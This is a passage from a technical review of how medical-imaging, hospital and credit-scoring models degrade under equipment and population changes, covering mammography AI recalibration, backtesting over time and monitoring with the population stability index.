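Mia would also have recalled 47 of 138 women (34.1%) with an interval cancer, which is a cancer diagnosed between screens after a clear result. A system that recalled 13.0% of women at random would have recalled about 18 of the 138. Recalling a woman doesn't guarantee that doctors will find her cancer, since 15 of the 47 had nothing visible on the mammogram even when experts looked again.

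All this concerns one product at one centre, but *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 systematic review, draws a general lesson from it for buyers. A screening programme buys a particular version of an AI system, calibrated for particular hardware, and both the version and the hardware are likely to change during the contract.

### Later evaluations in Aberdeen and London

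*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a study in which Aberdeen went on to use Mia with its own patients. Two people read the mammograms of 10,889 women in 2023 as usual. If they decided against a recall but Mia flagged the woman, senior readers looked again. The senior readers checked 1,345 women, recalled 55 of them and found 11 more cancers. The researchers estimate that keeping this extra check, and also using Mia as the second reader when it and the first reader both saw no reason to recall, would find 10.4% more cancers and cut the number of human readings by up to 31%.

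Because of the earlier experience, the service made no changes to its machines or their software during the study. That was a sensible way to measure Mia's value, but a hospital can't go without updates for years, and other services can't learn from the results what to expect after an update.

Kheiron also recommended recalibrating Mia before the study began. Governance rules and a lack of time prevented this, so the researchers used thresholds based on the older mammograms from Aberdeen. Mia flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% before. With samples this large, chance alone would rarely produce such a difference. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the increase may reflect natural variation in recall rates or a change in the machines' software, which had reached version 1.10. The service was also using a newer version of Mia. The study's data are not enough to tell which explanation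 is right, though monthly rates in the earlier data had varied by more than this even when the software stayed the same.

In London, Google's mammography system at first flagged too many women for recall. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system ran at 12 sites belonging to two screening services in late 2023 and early 2024, without influencing anyone's care. The Google-led team had used mammograms from around 2016 to set a threshold for each service, aiming for a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first human reader's.

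| | First reader, weeks 1–2 | AI, weeks 1–2 | First reader, after new threshold | AI, after new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 3.8% | 11.3% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Service 2 | 5.3% | 12.3% | 4.7% | 10% |

After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds. That was enough for the first service, but at the second service the system still recalled over five percentage points more women than the first reader did. The AUC was 0.98 in both the old and new data, so the problem did not show up in it.

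New equipment was one likely cause. In a larger test on 115,973 older mammograms, the same system had recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions, compared with 6.3% on an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia. Aberdeen also uses the Selenia Dimensions, so two unrelated AI systems recalled too many women on the same type of machine. But equipment may not be the only cause in London. Kelly and colleagues also mention eight years of changes in the women attending and in the human readers' habits, and recall rates varied a good deal from week to week.

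The UK National Screening Committee does not recommend AI for the national breast screening programme, according to the University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026). The EDITH trial is due to test it at sites across the UK. Those sites will have different machines and software, so the trial could show how well a threshold works outside a single region.

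### When the model has learned the machine

A new threshold helped in Aberdeen and London because the models still ranked women well. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known example of a model that learned something other than disease. The researchers trained neural networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH.

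A network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Hospitals differ in their machines, their image processing, and the small metal markers that staff place in the picture to show left and right. Pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH, so identifying the hospital helped predict it. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, using only the hospital, gave an AUC of 0.86. A network trained on both collections reached an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.82 on X-rays from a third, Indiana University.

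The network was therefore worse at finding pneumonia than its test result suggested. The drop at the third hospital doesn't show how much the network relied on recognising hospitals, because the patients there were different too. But the ranking by hospital shows that recognising hospitals can raise an AUC calculated from pooled data. Developers can guard against this by calculating the AUC separately for each hospital and each machine, because recognising a machine doesn't help to rank patients who were all scanned on it.

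Changing the threshold won't fix a model that depends on such marks, so it has to be retrained. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system designed in a way that made retraining easier. One network turned a scan of the back of the eye into a map of its tissues, and another used the map to decide how urgently the patient needed a specialist. The system made the wrong referral decision for 5.5% of patients on the original type of scanner and for 46.6% on another type. The researchers then retrained only the first network, using 152 scans from the second type of scanner, and the error rate on that type fell to 3.4% (four of 116 patients). With so few patients, the true rate could easily be twice as high, but the result suggests that the second network had been sound and that the errors had come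 from inaccurate maps of the new scans.

Recent mammography research has found both failures. In *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, a 2026 comparison covering four countries, the AUC fell by 0.2 to 0.3 when models were tested on data from elsewhere. A model with an AUC of 0.9 would drop to between 0.6 and 0.7, and no choice of threshold could make up for a loss that large. The equipment and the women both changed, so the drop can't be attributed to the equipment alone.

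Rothwell, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, come closer to isolating the scanner's effect. They applied four algorithms to 112,621 mammograms that readers had judged clear, to see how well each predicted later cancers. One English screening site used Philips machines and the other used GE machines. Three of the algorithms had almost the same AUC at both sites, but the fourth had an AUC of 0.62 on Philips images and about 0.68 on GE images. The likelier explanation is that the fourth algorithm handles Philips images poorly, because if the women at the Philips site had been harder to assess, the other three should have done worse there too.

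Philips machines were also a problem in Switzerland. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested ProFound AI, a commercial system that scores each examination from 0 to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from three types of machine. The median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE machines and 3 on Philips machines. Among women whose cancer was found at screening, the median was 75 on Siemens, 74 on GE and 28 on Philips.

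| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women flagged, one threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Cancers flagged, same threshold | 60 of 62 | 18 of 20 | 21 of 33 |
| Threshold chosen for the machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Women flagged, machine's own threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Cancers flagged, machine's own threshold | 58 of 62 | 18 of 20 | 25 of 33 |

With one threshold for all machines, the system would have missed more than a third of the cancers on Philips images while flagging only 5.0% of the women. This is the dangerous fall in scores described earlier. Separate thresholds cut the overall share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and caught four of the missed Philips cancers but still missed the other eight. Blum and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few Philips images. An executive at the company told them that most of the images came from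 Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

They conclude that a service may need to stop using an AI system on certain machines. This advice is reasonable, although 33 cancers are few to judge a machine by. The average of sensitivity (the share of women with cancer flagged) and specificity (the share of women without cancer cleared) was 11 points lower for the AI than for routine reading on Philips images, but also nearly 10 points lower on GE images. The researchers used the same women to choose the thresholds and measure the results, so the results with separate thresholds are probably a little too good for all three machines.

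### A procedure for equipment changes

These cases suggest a routine for hospitals that starts with a list of every machine whose images go to the model. The list should give each machine's manufacturer, type, software version and processing settings, along with the version of the model. Image files usually store most of this information. Staff can then compare the list with the equipment on which the developer tested the model. They should look for the exact type and version, because the preset threshold failed in Aberdeen even though Kheiron knew the manufacturer of the machines well.

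Before using the model to make decisions on images from a new scanner or software version, the hospital should compare the model's scores on old and new images of similar patients. The best comparison uses the same examinations for both. If only the post-processing has changed and the hospital has kept the raw detector data, the manufacturer may be able to process each old examination with both versions, so that any difference in the scores is due to the software. The hospital can also include past cancer cases whose outcomes it already knows.

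A new detector doesn't allow this, because X-raying healthy women twice to test a computer program would expose them to extra radiation. The hospital has to compare different women instead, matched on age, breast density and whether it is their first screen. Matching on first screens is especially important when human recall rates are the benchmark, because the first readers in the study by Kelly and colleagues recalled 11.8% of women at their first screen but only 5.5% of women overall. De Vries and colleagues suggest that checks could include realistic artificial breasts, called phantoms, that staff can X-ray as often as they like. A phantom can reveal that the images have changed, but a few phantoms can't show how the model's scores will be distributed across thousands of women.

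A large shift in recall rates shows up quickly, even without data on which women have cancer. Each of Aberdeen's machines handled about 300 women a month. At an expected recall rate of 5%, that means 15 recalls, and a threefold rise would mean 45.

Checking how many cancers the model finds takes far longer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 cancers found at screening. Aberdeen found eight per 1,000 women, so it would need between 19,000 and 25,000 examinations, which would take the whole service a year or more. By then the software may have changed again. Kheiron had too few cancers when it set the threshold for version 1.8 and had to ask for 35 more. A national collection of images from each machine and software version, with known outcomes, would spare each hospital from gathering its own.

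The hospital then uses some of the cases to set a threshold for each version and tests the threshold on the others. Until the results are satisfactory, the model can run in the background without affecting care, as it did in London. The hospital has to repeat the check after every update to a machine or to the model. Hospitals should arrange data access and the necessary approvals in advance, since delays with these prevented recalibration in GEMINI. Their contracts should also require manufacturers to announce updates before installing them. Some updates will still go unannounced, so hospitals need the alarms described under monitoring.

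### Four remedies and where they fail

A new threshold is the simplest remedy, but there are ways to correct the scores, the images or the model itself.

| Remedy | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold for each version | Recent cases, including enough with the disease | The model ranks patients badly on the new images |
| Prediction alignment | A few hundred new cases without outcomes, and old scores to compare them with | The patients have changed as well, or the ranking is bad |
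| Image harmonisation | Images from the old and new machines | The new images lack detail, or the conversion alters signs of disease |
| Training on many scanners | Images with known outcomes from each type of machine | A machine or version is unlike those in training, or disease rates differ between machines |

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, proposed prediction alignment, which moves the scores back to where they used to be. Let F_new(s) be the share of scores from the new machine that are at or below s, and F_old the same for the old machine. The method replaces each new score s with

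s′ = F_old⁻¹(F_new(s)).

For example, if a score of 0.45 is higher than 95% of the scores from the new machine, and 0.30 was higher than 95% of those from the old one, then 0.45 is converted to 0.30, so the hospital can keep its threshold.

The researchers, from Kheiron and Imperial College London, set a threshold that made sensitivity and specificity equal on Hologic images, then applied the model to images from three other manufacturers' machines. The two were no longer equal on any of them, and alignment largely restored the balance. On the IMS Giotto, alignment also raised sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 from 0.30 to 0.65. That value hardly changed on the Siemens and GE machines, so the method mainly restored the intended trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms. About 250 new cases were enough for the alignment. The method also adapted quickly to a simulated software update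 that made the images sharper.

Alignment needs no diagnoses, which is its great advantage but also its main weakness, because without them it cannot distinguish a change in the women screened from a change in the machine. Suppose a threshold recalls 5% of women at ordinary risk and 20% of women at high risk. A service that screens 10,000 women at ordinary risk recalls 500. It then starts inviting women with a family history of breast cancer, until half of the 10,000 it screens are at high risk. The same threshold now recalls 250 + 1,000 = 1,250 women, as it should. Alignment corrects for this increase as if the machine were inflating scores. It lowers the scores until the service recalls 500 women again, and 750 women who should have had more tests are told that all is well.

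The tests by Roschewitz and colleagues were unlikely to reveal this problem because the groups had similar rates of cancer: 2.5% in the Hologic images and 1.8% or 1.9% in the others. In a separate test on tissue slides, the rate was 50% in every group. Resetting a threshold to achieve a target recall rate, as the London researchers did, has the same weakness.

A hospital can reduce the risk by aligning scores only after a known equipment change and only on matched patients, rather than continuously. It can also compare the model's recall rate with that of its human readers. If both rates rise, the patients have probably changed. If only the model's rises, and it does so on the day of an update, the machine is the more likely cause. Some of the same researchers later developed the automatic method, mentioned earlier, for distinguishing a change in images from a change in prevalence.

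Harmonisation changes the images before the model receives them. Simple methods match the images' brightness and sharpness. More ambitious ones train a neural network to redraw images from one machine in the style of another. *Medical Image Segmentation*, a 2025 review, describes one such method for outlining parts of the heart, which adjusts both the images and the features the network extracts from them. Its outlines overlapped with the correct ones by more than 70% on average, where 100% is a perfect match. This is useful progress on a hard task, but it provides little evidence about whether redrawn images would preserve small tumours.

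Harmonisation can't restore detail that the new detector never captured. A network that learns to make new images resemble an old collection may also copy how often disease appears in that collection. It can improve the match by adding false tumours if tumours are more common in the old images, or by removing real ones if they are less common. Hospitals should therefore test harmonised images on patients with known diagnoses, and not just check that the images look right.

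Training on many scanners addresses the cause more directly, because the model has to learn signs of disease that appear in images from all of them. De Fauw and colleagues needed only 152 scans to adapt their system to another scanner. But this training can't prepare a model for every future machine or update. Although Kheiron had used images from four manufacturers' machines, a single software update tripled Mia's recall rate. Kelly and colleagues expect new thresholds to be enough for moderate changes, but think major changes in how machines produce images may require retraining.

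Adding hospitals can even make a model worse if disease is much more common at some than at others. The pneumonia network was trained on X-rays from two hospital systems, and recognising the hospital was so useful for prediction because their disease rates differed. Developers can remove this advantage by including the same proportion of sick patients from each machine. The predicted risks will then need adjusting for how common the disease is where the model is used.

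## Testing a model on later periods and at new sites

Hospitals differ in their equipment, patients, treatments and record-keeping, and these also change over the years, often at the same time. Developers can measure the combined effect before a model goes into use by testing it on cases from a later period or another site.

### Three ways to set cases aside

In a random split, developers shuffle all their records and hold some back for testing. In a later-period test, also called temporal validation, they fit the model on earlier records and test it on later ones from the same place. In a new-site test, or external validation, they test it at an institution that supplied none of the development data.

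Suppose that borrowers at one income level default at a rate of 5% in each of three years and 11% in the fourth, with equal numbers every year. After a random split, the fitting records and the test records both mix all four years. The model learns a default rate of

0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 11% = 6.5%,

and the test records also show 6.5%, so calibration looks perfect. Developers who fit the model on the first three years and test it on the fourth will see it predict 5% when the true rate is 11%. If the rate stays at 11% in year five, the model that passed the random test will predict only about six in ten of the defaults.

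| Test | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Overfitting | Harm from changes over time or between sites |
| Later period | Harm from changes between the two periods | Changes still to come, or problems at other sites |
| New site | Dependence on one site's patients, equipment or habits | Performance at a third site, or later at the same one |

Tests over time are still uncommon in medical research. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, checked the 23 papers from a 2022 conference on machine learning in health care and found that none had taken time into account. In their own data, testing on a random split usually gave a higher AUC than developers could have achieved with any model available at the time.

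A poor result at a new site can have causes other than a flaw in the model. The AUC can fall simply because the new patients are more alike, as van Amsterdam's work on case-mix shows. The new site may also define the outcome differently. One hospital might count a patient as having sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when a doctor records the diagnosis, and another only when laboratory results meet a set of criteria. The same predictions would then score differently at the two hospitals.

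### Backtesting step by step

A single later-period test depends heavily on which period the developers happen to choose. Backtesting repeats the test from many starting points by imagining that the developers had launched the model at various dates in the past. Zhou and colleagues call their version EMDOT (Evaluation on Medical Datasets Over Time). With ten years of records and an imagined launch at the end of year 6, it works as follows:

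1. Put aside all records from after year 6.
2. Divide the remaining records at random into a fitting set, a set for choosing the model's settings, and a test set. Keep all of a patient's records in the same set.
3. Fit the model and choose its settings.
4. Test it on the held-out patients from year 6, to see how it performs when new.
5. Without changing the model, test it on all the patients from years 7, 8, 9 and 10. In year 8, for example, the model is two years old.
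6. Move the launch to the end of year 7 and start again, and so on.
7. Average the results of all the models at the same age.

The averages show how performance changes as a model gets older. Backtests in finance often cover only the next period, because firms update their models constantly. Hospitals may use a risk score for many years, so Zhou and colleagues test each model on every later period. The averages are less reliable for the oldest models, because only the models launched earliest have enough years of later data.

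### All the history or a recent window

At each launch, the developers must choose how far back the fitting data goes. For a launch in year t, they can use every year from 1 to t, or only the last W years, from t − W + 1 to t. With t = 6 and W = 4, the recent window covers years 3 to 6. Recent records are more like the cases to come, but there are fewer of them.

Zhou and colleagues compared models fitted to the full history with models fitted to a window of four years, or four months for COVID-19, on eight medical datasets. They also fitted models to a random sample of the full history that was the same size as the window. If models fitted to this sample perform as well as those fitted to the window, any advantage of the full history comes from having more records.

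As the models aged, those trained on the full history were more reliable than those trained on only recent records in every dataset except one. In the intensive care, liver transplant and chest X-ray data, and in records of COVID-19 patients from southwestern Pennsylvania, the advantage came mainly from the larger number of records. The exception was a national dataset of 941,140 hospital patients with COVID-19, where training on the four-month window worked better however old the model was. Older records added little to such a large dataset with so few inputs, and the pandemic was changing quickly.

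Training on the full history helped for another reason in a US cancer registry with records from 1975 to 2013. In 1988, the registry added fields describing how far a cancer had spread, which made predictions of five-year survival more accurate. It dropped these fields in 2003, and the AUC of many models fell. For lung cancer, models fitted to a recent window with no records from before 1988 depended on the fields. Models also trained on the older records were better able to predict survival without them.

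Older records can also preserve what a lender has already learned. The statistician Robert Stine retells one of Hand's examples in his *Comment* on Hand's paper. A lender finds that drivers of white cars are bad risks and stops lending to them. A few years later, its recent loan records include no drivers of white cars, so car colour no longer appears to matter. The lender then accepts these drivers under its next scorecard and has to learn again that they are bad risks.

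A backtest of both choices is a better guide than a general rule, but it covers only the kinds of change that have already happened. Zhou and colleagues measured only how well the models ranked patients. The ranking stayed stable in the intensive care, liver transplant and chest X-ray data, but the predicted risks there may still have become less accurate, as they did with EuroSCORE.

### Waiting for the outcomes

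Hand studied how models age, using 92,258 personal loans that a major UK bank made between January 1993 and November 1997. Each loan ran for 24 months. The data contained 17 inputs, and 8.86% of the customers turned out to be bad.

He fitted two models to every second customer among the first 5,000. One was linear discriminant analysis, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. The other was a decision tree, which repeatedly splits customers into smaller groups based on their characteristics, and so can pick up finer patterns. He then tested both on the customers he had skipped and on every second customer after that, up to the 60,000th. Bad customers were rare, so he weighted a mistake about one of them roughly ten times as heavily as a mistake about a good one.

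The tree made less costly mistakes at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The bank could not have used the tree on its 5,001st customer, because it had to wait two years after that point to learn which of the first 5,000 would repay. At an average of about 1,560 loans a month, it would have accepted some 37,500 more customers by then, so it could have started using the tree only at around the 42,500th customer, when the lead was already fading.

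A bank learns the outcome of a loan sooner when the customer defaults early, so if it fitted a model only to customers with known outcomes, the sample would include too many defaulters. Survival models, which estimate how long a borrower will keep paying, can also use unfinished loans, which shortens the wait for data.

In his *Comment* on Hand's paper, the credit-scoring consultant Ross Gayler describes the usual delays in developing a scorecard. Lenders typically follow loans for at least a year, and they need time to collect enough applications, cover seasonal changes, and build and install the model. The oldest records are often three years old when the scorecard goes live. Lenders commonly use it for another three years, and sometimes for more than five, so those records may be six to eight years old by the time it is retired.

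Stine had a similar experience with a model to help a company choose new employees. The model passed the usual validation checks but was disappointing in use. It had taken two years to find out which employees had succeeded, and by the time the company tried to use the model, the economy and the applicants had changed. The company had also rearranged its application form to emphasise the questions that were important in the model, which probably changed the answers.

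The delay in observing outcomes is much shorter for many hospital models, although some outcomes, such as five-year cancer survival, take years to observe. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) gives typical delays of one to three days when the outcome is a transfer to intensive care, three to 14 days for sepsis, and two to eight weeks for a confirmed diagnosis in a specialist clinic.

The backtest by Zhou and colleagues doesn't allow for the wait for outcomes. A model hypothetically launched in 2000 learns from the five-year survival of patients diagnosed that year, which nobody could have known until 2005. By then, the model is already five years old on their scale. A realistic backtest needs a gap between the last training records and the launch at least as long as the wait for outcomes.

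Lenders can see changes in their applicants long before they know the effect on defaults. Forrest and Djurovic (2025), in *Drifts, Shifts and Instabilities in Scorecard Model Risk*, suggest also testing scorecards on hypothetical changes. In their example of 3,300 customers, the default rate changes most in one small group, rising from 5 of 100 to 26 of 121. Refitting the scorecard after this and some smaller changes cuts the weight of one input from 2.25 to 1.22. A lender that finds this sensitivity before launch knows which group to watch, but the test can't show how likely the change is.

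### Do simpler models last longer?

Hand took the tree's shrinking advantage as a reason to prefer simple methods, and argued that the extra accuracy of complex ones is often an illusion. He also found that, on ten datasets, linear discriminant analysis achieved between 85% and 100% of the improvement that the best published method made over always guessing the most common class.

In his *Comment*, the statistician Jerome Friedman interpreted the same results differently. In one dataset, the best method was wrong in about 1.4% of cases and the linear method in about 8.3%, nearly six times as many. He pointed out that if a machine that reads postcodes makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail.

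In *Rejoinder*, Hand (2006) replied that both readings were right for different purposes. Postcodes probably change little, so the ratio of errors may be the right measure for them. But where distributions change quickly, he would put little trust even in a cut in the error rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, because a slight shift in the distributions could outweigh it.

Friedman also denied that older methods are necessarily more stable. Most modern methods have a setting that limits how closely they fit the data, and developers who expect drift can tighten it. Many older methods have no such setting, and some fail completely when there are more inputs than cases. Hand agreed, but added that developers who don't know how much to tighten the setting have no reason to expect the modern method to do better than the simple one. He also accepted that drift may be more noticeable in credit scoring and fraud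 detection than in science and engineering, where Friedman found his examples.

Robert Holte, a computer scientist, gave more evidence for simple rules but limited Hand's argument in one respect. His *Elaboration on Two Points* (2006) describes a way to compare models when the costs of errors and the proportions of the classes are unknown. A small improvement can therefore still be meaningful despite this uncertainty.

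Stine wanted more real cases in which complex models had failed. Hand answered that such cases would not settle the matter, because a critic could always build an even more elaborate model that allowed for the drift and performed better. This is true, but the critic would build that model after seeing what had changed, which no lender can do. A backtest avoids the problem because it builds both the simple and the complex model using only data from before the change.

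The backtests by Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind. The table compares logistic regression, a simple method, with boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. The AUCs come from a random split.

| Prediction | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | As the models aged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer survival | 0.888 | 0.891 | Trees stayed ahead |
| Colon cancer survival | 0.863 | 0.868 | Trees led for about four years, then fell behind |
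| Lung cancer survival | 0.894 | 0.894 | Trees led for about four years, then fell behind |
| COVID-19 deaths, United States | 0.837 | 0.851 | Trees led for about seven months, then fell behind |
| COVID-19 deaths, southwestern Pennsylvania | 0.928 | 0.930 | About equal |
| Deaths in intensive care | 0.935 | 0.931 | Regression stayed ahead |
| Deaths on the liver transplant list | 0.846 | 0.854 | Trees stayed ahead |

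The simple method overtook the complex one in three of the seven datasets, as Hand would expect, but boosted trees kept their lead in two others. The colon and lung cancer results are not independent evidence, because both come from the registry that dropped the fields in 2003. They still closely match Hand's point about delay. The trees led for about four years, but developers would have waited five years for the outcomes, so the lead would have ended before anyone could use it.

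These results don't test Friedman's advice. Zhou and colleagues chose each model's settings on data from the same period as the fitting data, and Friedman argued that doing so constrains complex models too little when drift is likely. Boosted trees with tighter settings might have lost less performance over time.

Zhou and colleagues also cite an earlier study of wound healing in which combinations of models did better than single models when the researchers split the data by patient, but not when they split it by date. Developers who compare methods only on a random split may therefore choose a more complex model that performs no better in use.

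As a compromise, Gayler suggests that lenders fit a linear model first and then fit a tree to its errors. Most of the prediction then comes from the linear model, which is more stable. This limits the damage only if the tree's corrections are small, and lenders can check this with a backtest.

### Results from hospitals

Kopanitsa followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after their launch. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time. The table gives the AUC and the calibration slope (ideally 1) before launch, in the first six months and afterwards.

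| System | AUC before launch | AUC, first six months | AUC afterwards | Slope before launch | Slope, first six months | Slope afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration on a ward | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Adverse outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

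Calibration worsened early in all four systems, but in three of them the AUC hardly changed in the first six months. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have noticed the problem late. Over the first three months, the calibration slope fell by an average of 0.08, compared with 0.01 for the AUC.

The later figures for the first system show what this means for patients. Its slope of 0.71 came with an intercept of −0.36, which describes a general shift in the predictions. If both numbers come from the same fitted line, the real risk is given by

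log-odds of real risk = −0.36 + 0.71 × log-odds of predicted risk.

A patient with a predicted risk of 50% then has a real risk of 41%, and one with a predicted risk of 2% has a real risk of 4%.

Some of this apparent error may mean that the systems worked, because successful treatment after an alert makes a correct prediction look too high. Kopanitsa acknowledges this problem but doesn't measure it. The study also left out systems that had been retrained or had their thresholds changed, so it can't show how well models last when staff maintain them. It has a single author, and the results are hard for others to check because the systems are anonymous.

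A change in record-keeping can divide a hospital's data into two periods. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, studied 239,246 admissions to a US hospital between 2008 and 2019, recorded in the public database MIMIC-IV. They fitted models to each year's admissions to predict death in hospital, and tested every model on all 12 years.

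The models did best when the hospital used the same coding system in the fitting and test years. During the study period, it switched from the ninth version of the International Classification of Diseases, which has about 13,000 codes, to the tenth, which has about 68,000. The researchers had merged the codes into broad groups, but this didn't remove the difference. Models fitted after the switch also did worse on earlier years, so the models' age alone was not the problem. The death rate stayed stable, which rules out prevalence shift as the cause.

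Fernández-Narro and colleagues also sorted the years into two groups using only the data, and got nearly the same division as when they used model performance. They conclude that analysing the data in this way can give early warning of a fall in performance. The evidence for this is thin, because both divisions reflect a single event. Their statistical test also treats the 12 years as independent, although neighbouring years tend to be alike. The dates in the database are uncertain by up to a year, which may make the break look sharper than it was, but the main result held when they used three-year groups.

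Zhou and colleagues found fairly stable performance in the same database. They predicted deaths in intensive care for a different selection of patients, so the two results don't contradict each other. A change in codes most harms models that rely on codes.

The best-known failure at new sites is the Epic Sepsis Model, from a US maker of patient-record software. Many hospitals had adopted it, but Kopanitsa writes that in outside evaluations it ranked patients poorly and its predicted risks were badly calibrated. Even a widely used model therefore needs to be tested on a hospital's own patients.

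Many losses in performance at new sites are smaller. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. When researchers tested models on images from a different manufacturer's scanner or a different protocol, the AUC fell by 0.05 on average. An average can hide a much larger fall at one centre, so a hospital should ask for the results from each site, especially those most like itself.

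Two often-quoted figures are that 81% of 86 radiology algorithms did worse on outside data and that 91% of model-dataset pairs degrade over time. Neither percentage shows how far performance fell, and both depend on how large a fall has to be to count. In Kopanitsa's study, all four systems had a lower AUC after the first six months than before launch. Three lost at least 0.04, two lost at least 0.05 and none lost 0.10, so the share that "degraded" ranges from 100% to zero depending on the threshold. Even if nothing had changed, about half of all models would score slightly lower on a second test by chance. Before relying on such a figure, readers should check how the study defined degradation and whether the falls were large enough to change decisions.

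### Credit records during payment relief

The COVID-19 pandemic made credit models harder to test because many lenders let borrowers postpone payments. Borrowers who did so were not necessarily counted as behind, so a clean record could mean either that someone had paid on time or that they had been allowed to postpone payment.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 applicants have a clean record and would default at a rate of 3%, while the other 200 have missed payments and would default at a rate of 20%. Relief now allows half of the 200 to skip their payments without a mark on their record. The number of applicants with a clean record rises to 900, and their default rate becomes

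(800 × 3% + 100 × 20%) / 900 = 4.9%.

A scorecard from before the pandemic still predicts a 3% chance of default for each of them, or 27 defaults instead of 44. This is acquisition shift, because the same person now has a different record.

Relief can also hide defaults on the new loans. If 17 of the 44 borrowers who would have defaulted postpone their payments instead, the lender records only 27 defaults, the number the scorecard predicted. A later-period test would show perfect calibration, although the scorecard underestimates the risk by more than a third. Some of the 17 may recover, but the others will default when the relief ends.

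Loans made before the pandemic can have the same problem. A 24-month loan from January 2019 ran until January 2021, so its outcome may reflect relief even though its application doesn't. A short fitting window makes this worse, because nearly all the outcomes in it may come from the relief period.

Leaving out loans that received payment relief would lose evidence of how borrowers cope when many people lose work. It is better to record relief as a separate category and treat the outcome as unknown until normal payments have resumed for long enough to show whether the borrower can keep up. The lender can then report test results separately for loans from before, during and after the relief.

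## Monitoring a deployed model for change

Backtests cover only changes that have already happened, so lenders and hospitals also need to watch a model while they use it. They can compare new inputs and scores with the development data as soon as cases arrive. Outcomes arrive days or years later, and only for people the lender accepted or the hospital tested.

| What to watch | When it is available | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
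|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once | A new mix of people, new equipment | A new outcome rate among people with the same inputs |
| Scores | At once | Changes that affect the model's predictions | The same, and input changes that cancel out |
| Outcomes | Days to years later | Worse calibration or ranking | Harm during the wait, and problems in small groups |

Outcomes are the only direct evidence of performance, but a few of them don't prove much. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* gives the example of 100 new customers with an average predicted default risk of 5%. The bank expects five defaults within the year, but even if every predicted risk is correct, it will see eight or more about 13% of the time.

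### The population stability index

Banks usually monitor inputs with the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far the shares of cases in fixed bands have moved since development. If q is a band's share of the development data and P is its share now, then

PSI = Σ (P − q) × ln(P / q),

where Σ means adding up the results for all the bands. A band adds nothing if its share is unchanged, and a positive amount if the share has moved in either direction.

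Suppose 20% of applicants in the development data were under 30, 50% were between 30 and 49, and 30% were 50 or older. Among current applicants, the shares are 35%, 45% and 20%.

under 30: (0.35 − 0.20) × ln(0.35 / 0.20) = 0.084

30 to 49: (0.45 − 0.50) × ln(0.45 / 0.50) = 0.005

50 and over: (0.20 − 0.30) × ln(0.20 / 0.30) = 0.041

The PSI is therefore 0.13. By the customary cut-offs, which the review attributes to a 1994 textbook by Lewis, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial change. The change in this lender's age mix counts as small, but the rise in the share of young applicants from 20% to 35% could matter a great deal if the model predicts poorly for them.

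The cut-offs do not depend on how many applicants the lender has or how many bands it uses. Even if nothing has changed, the PSI of m applicants in k bands will average about (k − 1) / m, because random samples rarely match the development shares exactly. With 100 applicants and ten equal bands, the average is 0.09, and the PSI will exceed 0.1 by chance more than a third of the time. With 10,000 applicants, the average is 0.0009. A PSI of 0.05 would be far too large to be due to chance, but the lender would classify it as no substantial change.

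A lender can calculate its own cut-off by simulation. It draws m imaginary applicants from the development shares, computes their PSI, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the value that only 5% of the results exceed. This solves the problem for small samples, but in large samples almost any change is statistically significant. In an example from the review, 50% of 100,000 customers were men at development and 50.5% of another 100,000 are men now. Chance would produce a difference this large only about 0.15% of the time, but the difference is too small to justify rebuilding a scorecard.

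The review compares the PSI with several alternatives. The table applies them to the change in age.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Age example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | The formula above | 0.13 | Infinite if a band is empty in one group but not the other |
| Largest relative change | Largest change in a band's share, divided by its old share | 0.75 | Overreacts to small bands |
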